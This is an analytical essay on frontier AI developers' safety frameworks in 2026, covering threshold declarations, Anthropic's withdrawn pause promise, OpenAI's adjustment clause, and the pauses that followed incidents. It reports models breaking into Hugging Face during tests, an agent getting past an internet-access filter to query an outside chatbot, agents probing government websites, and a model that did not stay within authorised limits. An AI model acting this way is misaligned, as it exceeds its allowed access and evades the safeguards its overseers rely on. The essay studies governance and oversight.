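This is much stronger evidence than either developer had given for biology, because an attack on software either works or it doesn't. But one of OpenAI's two routes to Critical requires a model to find and exploit flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and readers still have to judge whether a browser, an operating system and a set of V8 flaws amount to "many". All the evidence in the announcement came from OpenAI's own tests, although the company had said in August that it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to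 test the model.

OpenAI announced the threshold crossing and its approval of the safeguards together. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its jailbreak tests. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted decoy systems that they could attack instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release, though at first only a small group of testers would have access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

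OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that securing its research systems had "incurred great cost and delays", only part of which followed from the threshold. The new monitoring took up computing power and could interrupt research. If a monitor raised a top-priority alarm, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI had introduced much of this after its models broke into Hugging Face, an incident that did not involve Astra. Because of the finding of 7 August, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and a significant number of workloads were still on hold eleven days later. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work.

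By 1 September OpenAI had already paid for most of these measures, so the formal declaration added little to its costs. The model predicts that developers will declare at such moments. It explains the 7 August announcement less well, because much of the work remained and OpenAI's framework, which ties disclosure to major deployments, did not require one. The announcement is therefore some of the better evidence for the accountability explanation. But concealment would have been risky, because outsiders were likely to discover Astra's abilities soon after its release, and the warning also had some value as advertising.

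Until September 2026, developers had declared crossings only where they had the safeguards ready or could build them within weeks. A supporter of frameworks would call this a success, since frameworks are meant to make companies prepare before they reach a threshold. A critic would reply that no company had reported a crossing when it could not meet the requirements that followed. Such a report was most likely for the threshold for automated AI research.

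### The AI-research threshold is redefined

As of October 2026, no developer appears to have declared that a model has crossed a threshold for automated AI research. The danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more. Each round would leave people less time to check that a new model was safe before it began working on the next.

Anthropic has changed its threshold for this danger several times.

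| Version of the policy | The threshold is met when |
|---|---|
| Before February 2026, lower threshold (AI R&D-4) | A model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| Before February 2026, higher threshold (AI R&D-5) | A model can dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling |
| February 2026 | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
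| July 2026 | Progress is, or is expected to be, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason |

The February version dropped the lower threshold and the duty attached to it. Williams and Freund explain that, under the new version, reaching the threshold committed Anthropic only to pursuing the relevant goals in its Roadmap.

The July wording comes from Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. It shifts the test from what a single model can do to how fast the company as a whole is improving its models. That may be a better measure of the danger, because many modest tools could speed up research as much as one brilliant model. But it also requires a company to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. The word "expected" makes a crossing easier to declare, since Anthropic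 can do so before any model has produced the full effect.

### METR's assessment and Anthropic's declaration

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic invited METR to examine this claim and gave it 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR saw test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three unreleased ones that were better than any publicly available model. The scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025.

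METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. It ruled out extra computing power as the cause, and thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long.

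Outsiders can check little of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He called the information commercially sensitive and said that publishing it could give others a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. Commercial and safety reasons both favoured redaction here, so readers cannot tell which one decided the matter.

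Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report, concluded the next day that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus again to say it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It did not base this finding on what it had observed from current models.

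The day before, Anthropic had published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It wrote there that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Still, Anthropic's statement in a document for investors was the first declaration that a threshold for automated AI research had been crossed.

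### Difficulty or avoidance

It is not obvious whether Anthropic took until November because the threshold was hard to measure or because the company did not want to say it had been crossed.

There is good evidence that measurement was hard. Even with unusual access, METR produced a range from well below a doubling to well above it. It reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it. Whether the threshold was crossed also depends on how one reads the policy. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, simple arithmetic suggests that progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI alone would then not quite have doubled progress, but it would still be the main reason progress doubled. The policy requires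 only that AI be a plausible reason, which supports Cotra's reading.

A change in trend also takes time to recognise. The steepening that METR dates to October 2025 might have looked like noise for months. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, Anthropic warned investors that it had not always noticed significant accelerations immediately and might miss them in future.

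The main evidence that developers avoid reporting a crossing is that Anthropic treated uncertainty differently in biology and in AI research. In biology, it activated safeguards because it could not rule out a crossing. In AI research, it said in February that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out, but concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, and replaced the threshold later that month. It again found its models below the threshold in August, and found the same for Mythos 5.2 in November while admitting that it was uncertain. The difficulty of measurement explains why Anthropic was unsure each time, but not why it counted uncertainty as a crossing only in biology.

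The consequences of declaring that a threshold has been crossed do offer an explanation. Anthropic could manage the ASL-3 requirements, whereas Karnofsky thought that the highest AI-research threshold in the old policy implied a pause or something close to it. The February rewrite removed that implication. He predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest in its Risk Reports once honesty had less serious consequences, and the November declaration gives his prediction some support. But Anthropic declared the crossing only after it had made the consequences of doing so much less serious.

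Other things had also changed by November. METR had seen the internal data and was free to publish its main conclusions, so Anthropic was less likely to keep them from the public by staying silent. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, acknowledges that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk meant Anthropic had more to lose by concealing something. Investors may also have liked the news that Anthropic's research was speeding up. But the evidence of acceleration was growing at the same time, so this one case cannot show which change mattered most.

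Some evidence suggests that Anthropic did not deliberately avoid reporting a crossing. McCandlish says that Anthropic started the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, and a company that wanted to hide a crossing would be unlikely to invite outsiders to look for one. Anthropic also declared the crossing based on what it expected, before it had designated any current model as having crossed the threshold. Most likely, the threshold was hard to measure, and for most of 2026 Anthropic resolved its doubts by treating it as uncrossed, which was the less burdensome conclusion.

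It is too early to know how the declaration will affect Anthropic. The company is delaying the training of its next model, but the declaration may not be the reason. On 26 October, two weeks before it declared the crossing, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay. Its stricter promises about "highly capable" models may not apply yet if no current model meets that description.

OpenAI has been publishing measurements of its agents' research performance without waiting to determine whether its self-improvement threshold has been crossed. *Research acceleration*, an OpenAI update on its internal use of AI, estimates that the agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35%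 of the time at launching them. Figures like these let readers follow the trend even if OpenAI never declares that the threshold has been crossed, and OpenAI argues that the law should require every developer to report them. They do not show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving as a result, which is what Anthropic's threshold depends on.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI also suggests basing shared standards partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate perplexity directly, so it would be harder to dispute whether a model had passed a given value. But perplexity measures general ability, and a model could pass that value without being able to help anyone build a weapon. OpenAI also says that it paused work in September without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable standards, and that this put it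 at a real competitive disadvantage. If every developer had to add the same safeguards at the same point, a company that reported crossing a threshold would be at less of a disadvantage.

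## Whether published commitments hold when rivals press ahead

A developer can easily keep a promise that never slows it down. If a rival is about to release a stronger model and the developer's own policy requires it to wait, it has to choose between following the policy and keeping its place in the market. In the invented example of the careful and careless firms, both published the same pledge because either could easily rewrite it. Readers can begin to tell such firms apart once keeping the pledge means losing ground to a rival.

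The four explanations predict different behaviour when rivals press ahead. A company that publishes to be answerable should keep its promise or openly admit breaking it. One that wants to set a standard should keep its promise longer than its rivals do, and one that cares about reputation should keep it for as long as the people it wants to impress are watching. A company worried about liability should change the promise before breaking it. If companies usually drop promises as soon as keeping them becomes a disadvantage, readers should give new ones little weight, even if the companies meant them when they made them.

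### An earlier set of promises

The broadest evidence concerns eight voluntary commitments that companies began making to the White House in July 2023. Sixteen companies eventually signed, making promises that included testing models before release and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric they wrote for the eight commitments. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%.

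The study measures disclosure rather than conduct, so a company that guarded its weights well and published nothing about it would score zero. The commitments also set no conditions under which a company had to stop work. The scores therefore show that many companies didn't document even promises that were fairly easy to keep, but they don't show what a company does when keeping a promise could weaken its position against rivals. Anthropic's promise to pause is a better test of that.

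### Anthropic's escape clause

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause scaling or delay new models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures, in a passage that Zvi reproduces. Under a narrow exception, which Williams and Freund quote, Anthropic might loosen these restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent the catastrophe. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have qualified.

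The second version of Anthropic's framework, from October 2024, had a much broader escape clause. It applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, on the reasoning that its models would add little to the risk. It promised that if it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to act.

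In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy set demanding future safeguards that the company could lower if rivals had weaker ones. The new policy sets more modest safeguards, and Anthropic will adopt stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The company kept its existing ASL-3 protections but turned protection against theft by state-backed hackers into a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

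### The argument for dropping the promise

In its collective-action argument, Anthropic assumes that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. This is truer of misuse than of accidents inside a company, such as the break-ins that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out during tests. A developer that stops dangerous training prevents its own accidents even if its rivals carry on.

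The argument also assumes that rivals would carry on, as Karnofsky expects. He thinks a pause by Anthropic would probably help rivals raise money and recruit, and that a leading company can better propose a general halt than one that has fallen behind. Williams and Freund see more value in a pause, which they think would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously and might have pushed others to act. A pause would certainly have been a costly signal, but both sides are guessing about whether it would have persuaded anyone.

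A third premise is that a company that paused would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky had in mind a pause that might last years, and a company that stopped for a few weeks would lose much less. The premise is therefore a reason against an open-ended promise to pause, but not against every such promise.

Anthropic appeals to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said it made no sense to leave the frontier if others were going ahead and Anthropic was not contributing "any additional risk". In an invented example, four companies have equally dangerous models. The first to release one without safeguards raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from zero to 2%. Each later release adds only 0.2 percentage points, because attackers already have what they need. The last three companies can each truthfully claim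 to have added 0.2 points, which together explains 0.6 points of the 2.6% total. If all four expect the others to go ahead, each can claim before any release that its own model would add only 0.2 points.

Anthropic's old escape clause limited this reasoning to cases where a rival had passed a threshold or was about to. Zvi objects that Anthropic is now willing to pass a threshold first, when the added risk might be large. The new policy does require Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if the company decides to proceed partly because its marginal risk is low. According to Karnofsky, the company must also discuss how its safeguards compare with those of its rivals, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

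Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real. But they think that if only strong regulation can solve it, as Anthropic argues, then Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. They acknowledge that the political environment makes this difficult.

### The options open to Anthropic

Williams and Freund compare three courses the company could have taken.

| Option | Main drawback |
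|---|---|
| Keep the promise and pause when necessary | Anthropic would fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research |
| Keep the promise and use the escape clause | Anthropic would have a reason to argue that its model added little risk, even if it added a lot |
| Drop the promise, explain why and add other measures | Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do less damage to its reputation |

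They prefer the third option, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They still consider the loss real, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They do not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic finds the risk unacceptably high and justifies going ahead anyway.

As a middle option, Anthropic could have kept its promise until it needed the escape clause, and introduced the new policy then. Karnofsky doesn't think this would have been obviously wrong, but he considered the change urgent because staff needed to know whether to plan for achievable goals or for whatever would make the risk very low. Anthropic could also have made more small promises that did not depend on rivals. Williams and Freund suggest promising minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board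 approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

Anthropic could also have promised to pause in specified circumstances. Karnofsky believes that pausing could be right in some situations even if rivals continued, and he has a private document describing them. He doubts that anyone could define those situations well enough in advance to commit to them, because they depend so much on the politics at the time and on what evidence people would find convincing. Outsiders therefore know that someone at Anthropic has thought about when the company should stop, but not what he concluded.

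### What Anthropic had promised

Critics say Anthropic broke a promise that people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, one of the most persistent, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In his account, which Zvi reproduces, some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Habryka also points to an old exchange with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. After someone complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear, quoted the passage about pausing, and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes".

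Hubinger has since argued that he had claimed only that the text made clear where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka replies that the condition that really mattered was whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea, because if they didn't, they could change the policy. He had set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

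Karnofsky answers that revision and escape clauses were part of the idea from the start. In its 2023 introduction to these policies, METR suggested that companies include some flexibility in case others rushed ahead. Karnofsky says that getting companies to pause voluntarily, without regulation, was never one of his main goals, and that he always expected the first version to change a lot. He began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, and thinks the year of work that followed shows that Anthropic could not simply revise its promises at any time. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, which he regrets. But he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what, or of who made important plans because of it.

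Drake Thomas, the employee who conceded that colleagues had made the commitments sound too firm, partly supports each side. He says no version of the policy explained what a "commitment" meant in a document the company expected to amend. He also thinks the very precise promises of 2023 were a poor way to reduce risk, though he felt something like grief at losing their spirit.

The critics have the better case about the 2023 text, because its exception was so narrow that a reader could reasonably conclude that ordinary competition would not release Anthropic from its promise. Karnofsky's case is stronger for the second version, since anyone who read the clause could see that Anthropic's safeguards depended on its rivals. Williams and Freund note, however, that the clause was in a footnote and that Anthropic failed to correct people who thought the promise was binding. Anthropic also did not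 use the clause in 2026. Doing so would have required it to identify a rival passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and to admit publicly how dangerous AI had become.

The timing also strengthens the critics' case. Thomas says many staff could see early discussions of something like the new policy in January 2025. The old policy remained the published one for another 13 months. A company needs to debate its rules in private, but anyone who joined or supported Anthropic in 2025 because of the pause promise lacked information that many employees had.

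Few of these critics think Anthropic should have paused just to keep its word. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but he wants people to hold the company to account for making the promise. Zvi thanks Anthropic for admitting the change before it broke the promise, and proposes that it now write "intends" where it used to write "commits". Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without a fixed threshold that triggers a halt, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

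Anthropic spent heavily to meet the ASL-3 standard and still maintains it, so its promises were not all empty. But it withdrew its promise to pause when its leaders expected to reach the higher thresholds fairly soon and judged the sacrifice too great. Readers could reasonably expect the company to keep commitments that are demanding but manageable, and to rewrite one that would stop it from competing.

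### OpenAI's adjustment clause

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

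OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards are stricter than those in Anthropic's old clause, which did not require Anthropic to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's. They are also hard to apply, because OpenAI would need to know how well a competitor protects a model, and competitors publish little about their safeguards. If two companies had clauses like this, they could not both keep lowering their safeguards, since each would have to stay above the other. In principle, the condition should therefore stop a race to the bottom, but each company would decide for itself whether its safeguards were stronger.

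Rivals' behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions outside this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and the safeguards on them. A rival's careless release could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient in an ordinary review. The framework does not make clear whether OpenAI would have to announce its acceptance of weaker safeguards as an adjustment.

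Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected the first reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. Other experts praised OpenAI for publishing the update and for its clearer risk categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update but accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments, because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose).

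The blog ailabwatch, which follows AI companies' safety practices, views the clause more favourably. Its post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the clause good because OpenAI would have to announce that it was lowering its safeguards and provide evidence that they were still better than its rival's. The clause could also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. But the blogger does not trust OpenAI to meet the second condition, and thinks the framework is too weak to constrain it much anyway.

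The same post describes a promise that OpenAI broke without relying on an escape clause. In 2023 the company said that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations, but according to ailabwatch, it ignored this commitment. The 2025 version provides for outside evaluation only if OpenAI decides that a model warrants it. The blogger considers that weaker but more honest, and Williams and Freund later made a similar point about Anthropic.

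*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) analyses which actions the framework demands, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses. It concludes that the framework guarantees no particular practice for reducing risk. If this is right, OpenAI has little need for a clause that lets it relax its rules, because its leaders already have enough discretion to do much the same thing.

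There seems to be no public record of OpenAI using the clause. In the summer of 2026 it added safeguards and stopped some of its work instead.

### The pauses of 2026

Karnofsky predicted that no leading company would slow down much because of its own policy. Within seven months, both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their work. These pauses count against his prediction only if the companies' policies caused them.

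| What stopped | Main reason given or reported | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in | An incident prompted it |
| OpenAI, from 7 August: Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra might have reached Critical | Yes, at least in part |
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August: reinforcement learning on models intended for release | The break-in, with Astra as a further concern | Mainly an incident |
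| OpenAI, until 28 August: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The need for safer training conditions | Partly |
| OpenAI, September: training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models | Agents getting around restrictions | An incident prompted it |
| OpenAI, September: the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Possibly |
| Anthropic, August: outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Its models' break-ins during tests | No |

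Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try things and rewarding success. This can be risky when the model is good at hacking, because breaking out of the exercise may be the easiest way to earn the reward.

OpenAI's pause on Astra work, announced with its preliminary finding about the model, is the clearest case of a threshold changing what a company did. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI may have been the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cybersecurity concerns.

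OpenAI paused less work than its framework might seem to require. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level. That commitment applies only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that failed its new security rules. It could argue that it had not yet classified Astra as Critical, or that the new rules were the Critical standard. But it had not added such a standard to the public framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether or when it met the condition for continuing.

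OpenAI has explained the two-week training pause in slightly different ways. On 18 August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. In its announcement that day, OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra as reasons for acting. Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused the training after the break-in to strengthen its research systems. The break-in was probably the main cause, since it had exposed a weakness that the framework had not prevented. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, The Next Web reported.

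OpenAI slowed down while its closest rival was growing faster. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) relays reports that OpenAI's annual revenue had risen from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August, while Anthropic's had gone from $9 billion to $47 billion by May. Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". Still, OpenAI declared Astra safe enough to release on 1 September, 25 days after it had paused the work, a much shorter delay than the years Karnofsky feared.

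OpenAI halted work again in September. Press Trust of India reported that on the 20th an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

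OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra may be better evidence that safety rules can hold. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI acted on these results before any customer had used the model. If it also rated this model Critical, its framework would have ruled out a release until the safeguards dealt with the danger of a misaligned model. But public reports do not establish that OpenAI shelved the release because of its framework, and a company has ordinary commercial reasons not to sell a product that ignores instructions.

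At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. By then it had withdrawn its promise to pause, and Williams and Freund record that the February rewrite of its policy also removed references to cyber operations. No published rule seems to have required it to stop. This supports Karnofsky's claim that dropping the promise did not mean Anthropic would go ahead regardless of the risk. It also suggests that a serious incident can make a developer pause, as supporters had hoped a public promise would.

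An incident gives a company reasons to stop that a forecast does not. Victims may sue, officials want answers, and engineers have to repair a broken system. A capability threshold is supposed to make a company act before an incident. Of the pauses in 2026, only the one on Astra work clearly began before an incident, though the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra may have too.

The pauses weaken one premise of Anthropic's collective-action argument. OpenAI's September pause shows that a leading developer will sometimes slow down alone. But no company has yet paused long enough for a rival to overtake it permanently, which is the situation Anthropic said it would not promise to accept.

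### Changing the framework and the people who apply it

OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework in the same month that its strictest part first seemed to apply. In 2025, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems came close to posing them. A rewrite that removed the duty to halt at the Critical threshold would fit that description and closely resemble what Anthropic did in February.

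OpenAI's stated plans point towards tighter rules. The company said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, covered training as well as release, and required stronger evidence that models behave as intended, and that it would involve outside organisations. The current framework has gaps that would justify a rewrite, since OpenAI never published what safeguards a Critical model needs. A complete halt may have been easier to promise in 2025, when the company had no model near the Critical level.

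In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks. Dent (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, and several outlets then treated it as fact. An OpenAI spokesperson told ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026) added the denial to her article, *OpenAI preparedness team*, the next day.

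The two accounts may describe the same reorganisation. OpenAI could have spread the work among specialists and still call them the Preparedness team, while people who had worked in a single central group might say that the team no longer existed. The framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the formal power to recommend safeguards, so the change would not in itself break a published commitment. It could still affect how well OpenAI keeps its commitments, because the group relies on evidence prepared by staff. The Financial Times also reported that Johannes Heidecke, a safety leader, had recently left the company. Outsiders can learn from the framework which body makes the recommendation, but not whether the people who test the models have enough time, expertise and independence to report unwelcome findings to it.

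## Whether outsiders can compare developers from what is published

An official deciding which AI company to inspect, or a researcher deciding which to join, needs to compare developers with each other as well as with their own promises. Frameworks could be comparable because they cover the same categories of risk. They could also set their thresholds at the same level, so that a model considered dangerous at one company would be considered dangerous at another. Or developers could measure abilities in the same way, so that equal scores indicated equal ability.

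Developers have come closest to stating the first two as purposes. Anthropic hoped that other companies would draw on its policy, and the current version begins with recommendations for the whole industry. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes a passage in which Google DeepMind says its framework will protect society effectively only if other organisations provide similar protection. OpenAI wants the law to require every developer to report how well its agents do research, which would help with the third. But no leading developer seems to have promised to run the same tests as its rivals.

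### What METR's counts show

METR recorded which elements appeared in the twelve frameworks published by December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Accountability mechanisms | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
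| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

METR also listed the risks that each framework covers. Eleven of the twelve mention biological or chemical weapons in some form, but only six mention automated AI research. Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Cohere's concentrates on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination. Outsiders can therefore compare the frameworks fairly well on biological and chemical weapons, but much less well on other risks.

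Some of these differences have a principled explanation, because companies that use different tests for which capabilities are relevant would produce different lists. According to The Decoder, OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Google DeepMind's list includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves out.

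Counting the elements in a policy does not show how demanding each one is. METR defines accountability as an intention to set up oversight, so a company can be among the twelve without having appointed an auditor. METR lists Anthropic among the companies that covered cyber operations, but the version of Anthropic's policy it used (2.2) described the threshold and required safeguards as "not clear at present". METR warns that each policy takes a distinct approach.

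Developers can also use the same label for different levels of capability, so a model could be rated Critical by Microsoft and only High by OpenAI. In the extracts METR collected, Microsoft rates a model High if it gives meaningful help with a known weapon to someone of medium skill, such as a person with a scientific education. OpenAI's High is close to this and concerns people with a basic technical background. But Microsoft rates a model Critical if it makes a known weapon much easier for someone of low skill, whereas OpenAI reserves Critical for novel threats or a model that can complete the laboratory work without human intervention.

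### One model under three cyber policies

The leading companies' thresholds differ most clearly in cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues set their wording side by side.

| Developer and version | What triggers the cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, High | The model removes an obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish |
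| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack, without human help |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Named as a possible danger, with the threshold left undefined |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | None |

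OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm would follow, compared with a world without generative AI. Both companies could therefore apply their own rules correctly to the same model and reach different conclusions. A model that can break into a reasonably well-defended company network on its own meets OpenAI's definition of High. But if each attack costs almost as much as hiring a skilled criminal, few extra attacks will happen, and Google DeepMind could conclude that the added harm is not severe.

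Not all of these texts are current. OpenAI's is, but Google DeepMind may have revised its framework since September 2025. On 20 July 2026, Anterola and colleagues still described Anthropic as having no cyber threshold, but the latest version of Anthropic's framework they cite is 3.2, from April. Anthropic had issued version 3.4 on 8 July. Anthropic's separate compliance framework does cover cyberattacks.

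Two models announced in April 2026 illustrate the effect such differences can have. Both attempted the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten in the first reported evaluation and six of ten in a later one. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos also met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic had no corresponding threshold.

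One argument for a common threshold is that Anthropic and OpenAI followed different procedures for similar models. But Anthropic, whose framework had no relevant threshold, imposed the tighter restriction. It gave Mythos only to selected partners, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards. Someone who had compared only the two frameworks would have expected OpenAI to be more restrictive.

### Putting the thresholds in one unit

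For deliberate misuse, Anterola and colleagues propose translating every company's thresholds into expected harm, which is the average harm to be expected over a year:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

In a hypothetical case, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into companies, and each success does $2 million of damage. If 1% succeed, the expected harm is $20 million. If an AI model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm becomes $60 million, so the model adds $40 million. If it also encourages another 500 attempts, the expected harm becomes $90 million, of which the model added $70 million.

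The result also depends on who can use the model. If the company cuts criminals' use of the model to a tenth by vetting customers, the $40 million falls to roughly $4 million. Open weights, which anyone can copy and modify, would raise the figure. Under this method, an assessor would first test what a model can do and then estimate the harm from each way of releasing it. The assessor could then place OpenAI's capability levels and Google DeepMind's harm threshold on one scale.

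Anterola and colleagues try this for a model as capable as Mythos. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (plausibly $100 billion to $1 trillion) and divide it among ten types of attack. For each type, they estimate how many extra attacks the model would cause and how many would succeed. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assume 5,000 extra attempts, a 60% success rate and $4 million per success, for a total of $12 billion. Across all ten types, they estimate that making the model publicly available would add $67.9 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime.

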